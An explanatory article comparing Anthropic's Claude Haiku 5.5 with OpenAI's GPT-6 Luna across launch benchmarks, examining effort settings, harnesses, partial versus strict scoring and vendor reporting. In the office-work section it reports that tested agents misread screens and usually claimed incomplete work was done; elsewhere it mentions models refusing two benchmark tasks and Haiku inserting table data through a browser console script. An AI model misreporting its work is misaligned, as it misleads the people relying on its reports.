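# Claude Haiku 5.5 compared with GPT-6 Luna and other small AI models

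## The two models and the launch scores

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small AI model that Anthropic released on 7 October 2026. Its closest rival is GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released fifteen days earlier. Both are language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. The term "small" describes how a company sells a model more than the model's size. Small models are cheap and fast, and they suit large volumes of fairly simple work. Larger models from the same companies cost much more but do better on hard problems.

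Anthropic published a table of test results with the release of Haiku 5.5, which scores higher than GPT-6 Luna on all six tests where both have a score. The two models have the same list prices for short prompts, so price is no reason to prefer either one for those. How much the test lead should count in choosing between them depends on who ran the tests, what software they used around the model, and how long each model could reason before it answered. The table gives much less information about these conditions than about the scores.

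### Where each model sits

Claude Platform Docs' *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic's reference page for developers, compares four of the company's models, listed here from most to least expensive: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku's list price for short prompts is one-twentieth of Sonnet's, by far the largest drop between adjacent models. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) dates the release of Opus 5.5 to 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 to 28 September and Haiku 5.5 to 7 October.

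*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends the model for quick, repetitive jobs such as writing summaries, querying databases and sorting requests into categories. It also suggests live customer support and work in a web browser, where slow replies are a nuisance. On its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for complex coding or office work and Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined tasks.

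Anthropic released the previous Haiku, version 4.5, on 15 October 2025. Its *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* described the model as roughly equal in coding to Sonnet 4, a larger model then five months old, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. The next Haiku came almost a year later. By then, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the old model was "very much showing its age". Some of the difference between the two Haikus is therefore just a year of progress across the industry, so Luna, which was released around the same time as Haiku 5.5, is a more useful comparison.

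OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna and the bigger GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models in the price list that Willison (2026) drew up that day in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*. Sol costs about as much as Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra costs more. Luna replaced a GPT-5.6 model of the same name, which was already Willison's favorite for building applications. Willison found only two cheaper models in OpenAI's history, both from 2025 and one of them far weaker. Anthropic therefore chose to compare itself with a model that was strong for its price.

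### Tokens, agents and effort

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and companies bill by the token. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in how they split it. Anthropic estimates that the same text takes about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, and Willison measured about 25% with one long prompt. Prices per token and token counts are therefore not quite comparable across models. Haiku 5.5 can read up to a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000.

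Several of the launch tests use the model as an agent, working through a task in many steps. The model proposes an action, such as a command to type or a button to click. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one, until it finishes or reaches a limit. The harness also determines which tools the model has, what instructions it starts with and when it must stop. A subagent is an agent that gets one part of a larger job from another model. Anthropic sees this as one of Haiku's main roles, with a bigger model planning the work.

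A score in such a test depends on both the model and the harness. In Anthropic's own results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Haiku 5.5 scored 45.9% without tools and 57.4% with them, a gain of 11.5 points. Sonnet 5.5 scored 56.9% without tools. Comparing that score with Haiku's score with tools would make the cheaper model look better, although it is 7 to 11 points behind under equal conditions.

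The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The model reasons by writing out working for itself, and the customer pays for those tokens as well. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with this setting. *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) lists its five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is medium for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but high for Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so comparing two Claude models at their defaults can mean comparing them at different effort levels. Willison reports that customers cannot switch off Haiku's reasoning altogether.

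Time and cost vary widely across the effort levels. Willison asked the model for the same drawing, a pelican riding a bicycle, at all five levels. At low effort the drawing took 7 seconds and cost a little under a tenth of a cent. At max it took 5 minutes and 9 seconds and cost about 3.4 cents, some 36 times as much. At the list price, those costs correspond to roughly 1,900 output tokens at low and 68,000 at max. The bicycle frame came out well at every level above low, so max did not improve on medium for that part of the picture. Willison made only one drawing per level, and the ratio will differ for other work, but the gap is large enough that any score is more informative when reported with its effort level.

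### The launch table

These are the results Anthropic published with the model, as Rijo reproduces them. Anthropic compares the model with its competitor, Luna, and includes Sonnet 5.5 for scale, in a column labeled "For reference."

| Test and version | What it covers | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Knowledge work | 1620 | 1437 | 735 | 1840 |
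| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 1578 | 1336 | 614 | 1824 |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | Computer use | 72.4% | 48.9% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Exam questions | 45.9% | no score | 10.2% | 56.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Exam questions | 57.4% | no score | 18.7% | 64.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agentic coding | 39.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Agentic coding | 46.4% | 42.4% | no score | 52.1% (xhigh) |
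| Chartography, no tools | Visual reasoning | 46.4% | 29.1% | 6.4% | 61.6% |

The two knowledge-work rows show Elo scores, which are computed from pairwise comparisons. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one would beat the other. The other rows show percentages. Higher is better in every row.

Haiku 5.5 beats Luna on all six tests where both models have a score, as Riley (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*. The table's other two rows are both for Humanity's Last Exam, and Luna has no score in either, so the table doesn't show which model is better on that test. Gangwar's claim that Haiku 5.5 beats Luna "across all benchmarks shared by Anthropic" is therefore slightly wrong.

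The six leads also vary widely in size. Haiku 5.5 leads by 23.5 points on OSWorld, 17.3 on Chartography and 22.8 on Terminal-Bench, where its score is more than double Luna's. Its lead on FrontierCode is only 4.0 points, and could plausibly disappear or reverse with a different harness or effort level, since tools alone moved Haiku's score on the exam by 11.5 points. Its Elo leads are 183 points on GDPval-AA and 242 on AA-Briefcase.

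Gangwar also claims that Haiku approaches the far more expensive Sonnet 5.5. This holds on some benchmarks, with Haiku within 6 points of Sonnet on FrontierCode and within about 12 on OSWorld and both versions of the exam. But Haiku falls far short on Terminal-Bench, scoring 39.2% to Sonnet's 70.6%, which fits Anthropic's advice to use a larger model for complex coding.

Haiku 5.5 outscores Haiku 4.5 in every row that has scores for both, and its score is usually a multiple of the older model's. According to Riley, Anthropic said its tests found far fewer instances of misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers did not intend, in Haiku 5.5 than in Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the company's tests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in coding sessions, up from 66.6%, and about 82.6%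 when operating a computer, up from 58.9%.

### At which effort, and by whom

Only one of the 29 scores in the table is labeled with an effort level. It is Sonnet 5.5's 52.1% on FrontierCode, which Anthropic ran at xhigh, above the model's default of high. Haiku 5.5's and Luna's scores have no effort labels, so Haiku's may not come from its default of medium.

The lone label may mean that all the other results share a different setting. If so, that setting could well be a high one, since companies like to show a new model at its best, but this is a guess. If Anthropic ran Haiku 5.5 at max, a customer who leaves it at medium would probably get somewhat lower results than the table shows, and one who turns it up to match would wait longer and pay more. If Anthropic ran it at medium, the scores are what an ordinary user gets, and the lead over Luna is more impressive than it looks.

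Rijo describes all the figures as vendor-reported and refers to the Haiku 5.5 system card, the technical document Anthropic issues with the model, for details of how the evaluations ran. "Vendor-reported" indicates who published a score but not who ran the evaluation, which matters a good deal for a rival's model. If Anthropic ran Luna itself, a competitor chose Luna's harness and settings. If Anthropic copied Luna's scores from OpenAI or an outside tester, the two columns may come from different harnesses, and part of the gap between them may have nothing to do with the models.

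The two missing scores evidently don't prove much about where the other scores came from. Anthropic could presumably have run the exam questions on Luna, so the gaps suggest that the table was assembled from published figures. But Haiku 4.5 also lacks a score, on FrontierCode, and Anthropic could have run its own model at any time.

The "AA" in GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase stands for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes their capability, speed and cost. Anthropic therefore did not devise these two tests, but it chose to include them and published the scores. All six leads over Luna are results reported by Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from them. That is no reason to think the results are false, but measurements by people who sell neither model deserve more weight.

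### Why the version of a test matters

Five of the seven tests in the table have a version number. Maintainers may revise a test because models have become too good at it, some tasks are faulty, or the grading accepts answers it should reject. A revision can change the tasks, time limits, harness or scoring, so percentages from different versions are not directly comparable. Anthropic's OSWorld figures cover only the offline subset, and its FrontierCode figures cover only the portion called Main, so neither set is directly comparable with other people's scores on the full test.

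Haiku 4.5 is a good illustration, because the model has not changed since 2025 and the tests have. At its release, Anthropic reported a score of 41% on the version of Terminal-Bench then in use, which *Anthropic launches new version of scaled-down ‘Haiku’ model* (Brandom, 2025) noted was on a par with GPT-5. It scores 0.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 because that version is much harder, not because the model can't program. Anthropic's product page from the time of the release, *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, lists a score of 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, which is absent from the 2026 table. A reader who overlooked the version number would compare Haiku 5.5's 39.2% with the old 41% and conclude that Anthropic's small model had become slightly worse at working in a command line over the year.

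## Operating a computer: OSWorld 2.1

Haiku 5.5's widest percentage-point lead over Luna is on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer as an office worker would. Haiku scored 72.4% and Luna 48.9%. Differences in how the models were tested probably don't explain a lead this large. But Haiku reaches 72.4% only at its highest effort setting, and that score very probably includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the share of tasks it finished is a good deal lower.

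### How the test works

The first OSWorld dates from April 2024, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains the test. The original test had 369 fairly short tasks. In *OSWorld2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argued that such tests miss the realism, complexity and length of real computer work, and introduced a harder set of 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. Steel.dev, a software company that tracks published results, puts the average at roughly 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

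Length makes a task harder even when each step is easy. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can never recover from a mistake would finish a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task only 4% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so length lowers their success rate less than this.

The agent uses a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the Ubuntu operating system. It sees the screen through screenshots, acts through the mouse and keyboard, and can take up to 500 actions by default. A script then checks the machine's final state.

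In one of the public tasks that Steel.dev lists, the agent has to open the page for the hotel Le Meurice on a booking site called TravelHub, select the Deluxe Suite, and stop before the point where the user enters personal information. An agent might click the address bar, type the site's address, search for the hotel and scroll past the other rooms until the suite appears in a screenshot. It would then click the suite, check in the next screenshot that it was selected, and stop. Other tasks give less guidance. One is "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system," and the agent has to work out what the claim should contain.

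Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, some weighted more than others. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task, and the strict score is the percentage of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. For example, an agent that passes checkpoints worth 90% of a task's credit gets 90% for that task in the partial score and zero in the strict score.

Haiku's 72.4% is very probably a partial score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a far more expensive model, reports a partial score of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 but a strict score of only 41.7%. On the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, Opus 5 ranks first with a strict score of 44.33%. It would be very surprising if Anthropic's cheapest model finished 72% of such tasks. Leiphone's *Claude Haiku 5.5 降本背后* (Zheng, 2026) calls the figure a completion rate, probably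 by mistake.

### Version 2.1 and the offline subset

Steel.dev distinguishes two releases of version 2.0 before 2.1 appeared, dated 24 June and 8 August, with different tasks and grading. Judging by its number, version 2.1 seems to be a further revision of the same test, so the design described above probably carries over. Scores from 2.0 are therefore still useful for judging how the test behaves.

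The offline subset presumably leaves out tasks that need a live internet connection. The original *OSWorld* similarly let testers exclude eight Google Drive tasks because they depended on the network. The subset can still include plenty of browser work, since version 2.0 comes with 31 websites that testers host themselves.

Leaving out the live internet makes results easier to repeat, because a real website may change between runs. It also removes some of the difficulty of ordinary browsing. Zheng warns that companies need to test separately how the model handles changing pages, access restrictions and unexpected errors in the setting where they plan to use it.

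The offline subset doesn't seem much easier than the full benchmark, at least for strong models. According to Steel.dev, Opus 5 scored 70.6% in Anthropic's run of version 2.0 and 70.2% in OpenAI's run of the offline subset.

### The lead over Luna and the gap to Sonnet

OpenAI may well have produced Luna's score itself, using a different harness. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that it generally takes other developers' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs rival models itself. OpenAI's recent OSWorld scores are for the offline subset, while Anthropic described its Fable 5.1 test as covering all 108 tasks. Anthropic's switch to the subset for Haiku would make sense if it wanted a result comparable to a score OpenAI had published for Luna.

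Test conditions can move a score by several points. In the benchmark's own tests, Opus 4.8's partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8% when it could send actions in batches, but Opus 4.7's did not improve. Opus 5 at max effort scored 68.3% in one Snorkel run listed by Steel.dev and 77.7% on Snorkel AI's own leaderboard. Haiku's lead over Luna is two and a half times as wide as that gap of about 9 points, so a different harness might shrink the lead but is unlikely to erase it.

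Haiku's lead over Luna may be proportionally larger in finished tasks than in partial scores. On version 2.0, models with partial scores between about 67% and 73% finished 28% to 39% of the tasks, while models with partial scores around 49%, like Luna's, finished 13% to 19%. If version 2.1 follows the same pattern, Haiku would finish about a third of the tasks and Luna about a sixth.

Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, 11.5 points above Haiku. Haiku covers about two-thirds of the distance from Luna to Sonnet, at a twentieth of Sonnet's token price. Anthropic presumably tested both of its models the same way, so differences between harnesses should affect the gap between Haiku and Sonnet less than the gap between Haiku and Luna. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet looks larger when measured by missed credit. Haiku missed 27.6% of the available credit and Sonnet 16.1%, so someone finishing the work would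 have about 1.7 times as much left to do after Haiku.

### What a score costs

Anthropic also published a chart of OSWorld scores against cost per task. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) gives three points from the chart in *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna...* (2026). The last column here is the cost divided by the score.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
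| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 42.0% | $0.07 | $0.17 |
| Haiku 5.5, max effort | 72.4% | $0.61 | $0.84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | $1.45 | $9.24 |

The launch table therefore reports the score at max effort. A customer who leaves Haiku 5.5 at its default of medium effort should expect a score between 42.0% and 72.4%. At low effort, the model scores 6.9 points below Luna's published result, so its lead depends on a higher effort setting.

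If Haiku's score rises by the same amount each time the cost doubles, it would match Luna's 48.9% at about 11 cents a task. The score may well rise faster at first and level off later, in which case Haiku would match Luna for less. Either way, Haiku is cheaper at that score only if Luna's run cost more than Haiku's would.

The comparison with Haiku 4.5 doesn't require such an estimate. Even at low effort, Haiku 5.5 scores more than two and a half times as high for about a twentieth of the cost. Larger models have also cost far more on this kind of work. Steel.dev puts the cost of running GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, on OSWorld 2.0 at about $2,750, or about $25 a task, for a partial score of 49.5%. Haiku 5.5 at max effort costs about a fortieth of that, though on a different version of the test.

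The last column of the table is the cost per solved task if the scores count solved tasks. If they are partial scores, it is the cost of one task's worth of credit, which may be spread over several unfinished tasks, and a finished task costs more. If Haiku 5.5 finishes a third of its tasks at max effort, each finished task costs about $1.80. At low effort it might finish a tenth, since Sonnet 4.6 finished 8.3% with a similar partial score, and each finished task would cost about 70 cents. Haiku 4.5 would cost more than $30 per finished task, because even models with partial scores of around 22% finished fewer than 5% of their tasks.

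Low effort is cheaper by both calculations, but they leave out the cost of failure. Someone has to notice that a job is incomplete, then repair it or start again. If low effort finishes an estimated tenth of tasks and max effort a third, low effort fails nine times for every finished task and max effort fails twice. Low effort saves about $1.13 per finished task, but the seven extra failures cancel that out if each costs more than 16 cents to deal with. If the published scores counted finished tasks, the break-even point would be about 68 cents, or less than a minute and a half of work at $30 an hour. Max effort is therefore probably the better value for most office work.

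Agents also make their failures hard to notice. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Haiku 5.5 at max was one of five models that lost no points to browser actions, which is good independent evidence that it can operate a page. Models lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. The top models did slightly better with code tools than with the browser, at a half to a third of the cost. Customers who work mainly with office files may therefore be better off giving the agent code tools instead of a browser.

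### Changing tasks and imperfect grading

At its release, Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on the earlier OSWorld, ahead of the larger Sonnet 4 at 42.2%, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. It scored 15.7% on version 2.1, 35 points lower, probably because the newer tasks are about ten times as long. The real drop is probably larger, because the original test marked each task as passed or failed, while the new score probably includes partial credit.

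Scores from the original test were hard to compare even with each other because its maintainers kept changing the instructions, a practice Epoch AI criticized. A July 2025 release, which XLANG Lab presented as an improved version called OSWorld-Verified, changed most of the instructions and grading functions. The maintainers have since changed a further 10% of the instructions.

Version 2.0 has the same problem. Anthropic found faults in the setup and grading of some tasks, reported them to the authors, and tested Fable 5.1 with its own fixes. It warns that the results are not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade tasks that a script can't grade alone. A Claude model might score another Claude model slightly too high, and an outside grader would remove that doubt.

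Steel.dev notes that few people other than the benchmark's authors have reproduced its results. Two of the companies that publish scores, Snorkel AI and Simular, helped create the test, and Simular's entry is its own agent.

Epoch AI also points out that the original OSWorld grades only the end state, so an agent isn't penalized for reaching it in an unexpected way. When 量子位 tested Haiku 5.5, it asked the model to add GPT-6 and DeepSeek prices to the table on Anthropic's launch page. Haiku opened the browser's developer console and inserted them with a script. A checker that looked only at the finished table would pass this, but a company using the agent in its accounting system might also want to know how it entered the numbers.

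## Writing software: Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode

Haiku 5.5 scored higher than Luna on both coding tests in Anthropic's launch table, but by quite different margins. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Haiku scored 39.2% and Luna 16.4%. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Haiku scored 46.4% and Luna 42.4%, a lead small enough to be chance. The margins probably differ mostly because of the tests' scales. Current models score within a narrow range on FrontierCode 1.1, where even Sonnet 5.5, which is much stronger at programming, is only 5.7 points ahead of Haiku.

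### Long jobs in a command line

Terminal-Bench tests what an agent can do in a command line, a text window where a user types instructions to a computer. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, all from version 3.0. The Terminal-Bench team drew them from seven fields, and the required outputs include chip designs, formal proofs, music scores, engineering drawings and business decisions as well as ordinary programs. Anthropic's label for the test, "agentic coding," is therefore a little narrow.

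A program called Harbor runs the test. It starts each task in a container, an isolated software environment, and a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex passes the model's commands to the container. The agent is told its time limit and may use the internet, though its instructions forbid looking for solutions to the task. When the agent stops, Harbor copies its files into a second container and checks them there, so the agent can't tamper with the checks. The task counts as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit. The Terminal-Bench team's example command makes five attempts at each task, or 330 in all.

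Luna's score comes from the public leaderboard. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists it at 16.4%, plus or minus 2.7 points for variation between runs, which matches Anthropic's figure. Luna ran at max effort in Codex, its own maker's software. So Anthropic did not choose Luna's settings for this test, and they look about as favorable as Luna could get.

Haiku 5.5 has no entry on that leaderboard, but Sonnet 5.5's entry is a reason for caution about Anthropic's figures. Sonnet 5.5 scored 61.8% there, also at max effort, compared with 70.6% in Anthropic's table. The 8.8-point gap is too large to be chance, so Anthropic probably ran its own models under more favorable conditions, perhaps with a higher output limit. The Terminal-Bench team noticed that an earlier model, Sonnet 5, had trouble staying within its maximum output, and said it had not turned on the setting that raises the maximum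 to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic may well have turned it on for its newer models.

If Haiku benefited as much as Sonnet did, its leaderboard score would be between 30% and 34%. That is still about twice Luna's score.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the variation between runs. With only 66 tasks, a different selection could move the gap between two such models by 7 or 8 points in either direction (one standard error, treating the two scores as independent). Haiku's published lead of 22.8 points is three times that size, and the reduced lead of 14 to 18 points is about twice that size. Haiku is very likely the better model at this kind of work, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

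### How Haiku 4.5 fell from 41% to zero

Haiku 4.5 scored 41% at its release. That score must come from the first generation of the test, since Snorkel AI dates version 2.0 to the following month, November 2025. Version 3.0 replaced every task in July 2026.

Other models also did much worse on the new tasks. The earlier Luna, from the GPT-5.6 family, scored 75.7% on version 2.1 and 14.3% on version 3.0, according to the Terminal-Bench team. Sonnet 5 fell from 74.6% to 14.6%, and Fable 5, one of the two best models on the new set, fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. Given these drops, it isn't surprising that a small model from 2025 solved none of the new tasks. The zero is probably exact, since a single success would have given a score of at least 0.1% unless Anthropic made about 2,000 attempts.

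The change from 3.0 to 4.0 was much smaller. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task a limit of eight hours, long enough that the strongest models rarely run out of time. It also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, with every current model solving them in all five attempts. Models refused to attempt two others, two had publicly available solutions, and two had faults the team couldn't fix. Fable 5 gained more than 10 points from the revision, while Sonnet 5 lost about 2.

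Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what testers have to redo after an update. A change to the first digit means rerunning the models, a change to the second means only regrading the saved work, and a change to the third leaves the scores as they are. By that rule, scores from 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable, even though the two versions share most of their tasks.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

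FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It is designed to measure whether a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, would accept a model's change. Maintainers often reject code that passes all its tests but is badly written. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require. The full set, Extended, has 150 tasks, and Main is the hardest 100.

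The agent gets a copy of the project, a short description of the change, and the project's usual rules for testing and style. It has to work out the rest, as a human newcomer would.

One task asks for a new function to print every warning in the program. The function should add the prefix "warning:" and send the text to the standard error stream, where programs normally report problems. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function correctly, but for warnings several lines long, it sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. A user would see no difference. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, however, only the first line would go there. The maintainer would accept a solution only if all warning text went through the function, so this one got zero.

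These conditions are called blockers. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns a weighted share of the remaining points for qualities such as readability. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Cognition also runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another check penalizes changes to files unrelated to the task. One language model judges style, and another adapts the reference tests when a valid solution uses names the tests don't expect.

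Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort level it offers, averaged the scores for each level, and reported the highest average. Sonnet 5.5's score in Anthropic's table is labeled "xhigh", probably because that level did better than max.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to any run that looked up a solution online. Epoch AI takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check. Cognition sensibly keeps the tasks private to stop them from leaking into training data, but this also means outsiders can't inspect the grading.

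### Whether four points is a real lead

Terminal-Bench's margins of error give a rough estimate of FrontierCode's. Models that score between 35% and 50% on Terminal-Bench have margins of about 3.5 points over 330 attempts. FrontierCode Main has 500 attempts (five runs of each of 100 tasks), so its margin would be about 2.8 points if results vary to a similar degree. The margin on a difference between two models is about 1.4 times as large, or about 4 points.

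Haiku's lead over Luna is also 4.0 points, which is about the most that variation between runs alone could produce. The choice of tasks and differences in harness add further uncertainty. A buyer can reasonably treat the two models as roughly level on this test, with Haiku slightly more likely to be better.

The scale of the test matters too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October and gives scores for six models on both that version and version 1.1. The 1.1 scores are almost certainly for Main.

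| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models' scores span 7.6 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 21.6 points on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 leads Grok 4.7 by 7.0 points on version 1.1, 16.9 on version 2.0 and 27.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A small lead on FrontierCode 1.1 can therefore accompany a large one on other tests.

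The same compression appears among Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Haiku's score is 42% of the way from Luna's to Sonnet's on Terminal-Bench and 41% of the way on FrontierCode. Given the margins of error, the match is this close partly by luck. Still, the three models rank in the same order on both tests, with roughly the same relative spacing, so it is less likely that the FrontierCode results reflect a special strength of Luna's or weakness of Haiku's.

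Luna may also be unusually poor at long jobs. It scored 16.4% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, not measurably different from the 17.3% of its GPT-5.6 predecessor. FrontierCode 1.1 tasks require fairly small patches, so a model that loses track of its task over several hours of work could still do reasonably well on them.

The newer version should separate the two small models better, since its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in larger projects. It also adds security and performance tasks and applies stricter standards. The composite index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* already uses it. Cognition places both Luna and Haiku at the low-cost end of the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both score and cost. So on version 2.0, whichever of the two scores higher also costs more to run, and some buyers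 would still be right to choose Luna.

### The gap to Sonnet

Terminal-Bench shows more clearly what a customer gives up by choosing Haiku over Sonnet 5.5. In Anthropic's results, Haiku failed 60.8% of the time and Sonnet 29.4%. As with OSWorld, differences in test conditions should matter less here than in the comparison with Luna, because both models are Anthropic's. A developer who gave both models the same long jobs would have to fix about twice as many of Haiku's.

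Sonnet scores 52.1% on FrontierCode 1.1 and Haiku scores 46.4%. The 5.7-point gap is a little more than the likely margin of error, and the compressed scale probably understates the difference. Haiku is a twentieth of the price, but these scores aren't good evidence that it writes code almost as well as Sonnet.

On its product page, Anthropic recommends larger models for complex coding and limits Haiku's role to direct edits and small, specific changes, including ones repeated across many files. In such jobs, someone has already decided what to change. The failures on Terminal-Bench suggest that Haiku is much less reliable when it has to make that decision itself and then stick to it for hours.

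However, Sonnet's run on the public leaderboard cost about $7,300, or $22 an attempt, while Luna's cost roughly $100. Sonnet costs far more per token and used five times as many tokens.

### Devin Fusion

A customer can also use an expensive model and a cheap one together. Cognition sells this arrangement as Devin Fusion, and its *Watch Devin Fusion work* describes how the two models divide a job. The cheap model, called the sidekick, fetches information and skims the sources. The expensive model then makes a plan and hands the sidekick small, well-defined pieces of it. The sidekick keeps its own record of the work, so the expensive model doesn't have to read everything the sidekick reads. According to Cognition, the expensive model also reviews the result.

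Fusion scored 66.2% on FrontierCode with Opus 5.5 in the lead and Haiku 5.5 as sidekick. 量子位 reports that this was higher than either model scored alone. The score almost certainly comes from a different set of tasks than the 54.6% that Opus scored on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition published its earlier Fusion result on Extended, which includes 50 easier tasks, and adding a weaker assistant is unlikely to improve Opus by 11.6 points on the same test.

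Opus 5.5's own score on Extended can be estimated. On the first version of FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, so it must have averaged about 87% on the 50 easier tasks. If Opus 5.5 does equally well on those tasks, it would score 65.4% on Extended. If it gets full marks on them, it would score 69.7%. The pair's 66.2% is near the bottom of that range. Another clue is Fable 5.1's score of 63.6% on Extended at medium effort, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates Opus 5.5 as Fable's equal on most work.

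So Fusion probably matches Opus for less money. It may have scored slightly higher in a particular run, or against Opus at a lower effort setting, in which case 量子位's report would be correct for that comparison. Cognition itself promoted the earlier version of Fusion for its lower cost. With Fable 5.1 available as the lead model, Fusion scored 63.2% at $1.43 a task, compared with 63.6% at $2.68 for Fable alone, a 47% saving for a negligible difference in score.

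The saving from a cheaper sidekick depends almost entirely on how much work the lead model can safely hand over. For short prompts, Haiku's tokens cost a fortieth of what Opus's do, according to the prices Rijo reports. If Haiku handled half of the tokens in a job, the bill would fall to about 51% of what Opus alone would cost, and a free sidekick would only lower it to 50%. A sidekick that makes fewer mistakes is worth more than one that is slightly cheaper, because the lead model has to use its own expensive tokens to fix them.

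Cognition has an interest in these results because it wrote the test, runs the leaderboard, sells Fusion, and was one of the customers whose results accompanied the launch of Haiku 5.5. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote the FrontierCode announcement, also appears in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional article about Cognition's use of Claude, as someone who has tried nearly every Claude model inside Devin. These ties don't seem to have tilted the leaderboard toward Anthropic in any obvious way, and Cognition singled out an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as good for its cost on version 2.0. The Fusion score deserves more suspicion than the scores of single models, because Cognition was grading its own product on its own private test.

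The result is also weak evidence of how Haiku compares with Luna. Opus did the planning and reviewing, and Luna might have done just as well in the sidekick role. A fair comparison would keep Opus in the lead and change only the sidekick.

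## Office work: GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase

Haiku 5.5's best-supported leads over Luna are on the two office-work tests, by 183 Elo points on GDPval-AA and 242 on AA-Briefcase. An outside company almost certainly ran both models in the same harness on each test. The same can't be said of Terminal-Bench. But Haiku needs a lot of reasoning to reach these scores. On GDPval-AA it scores 1620 at max effort but 1277 at medium, its default, which is well below Luna's published 1437.

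### How GDPval-AA works

OpenAI's GDPval is a set of work tasks covering 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives one example, in which the sound technician of a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot showing each venue where to put the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers. The instructions run to several paragraphs and specify that the drummer sings but doesn't use an in-ear monitor, that the bass player also plays an accordion, and that the monitors have to be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. Many different drawings would be acceptable, but an agent can easily miss a detail.

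In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis runs each model once on each of the 220 public tasks. The model works in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness, on an isolated Linux machine that holds the task's reference files. It can run commands, search the web, read web pages and look at images. It has up to 250 turns, each with one message and any tool calls in it, and finishes by submitting its files.

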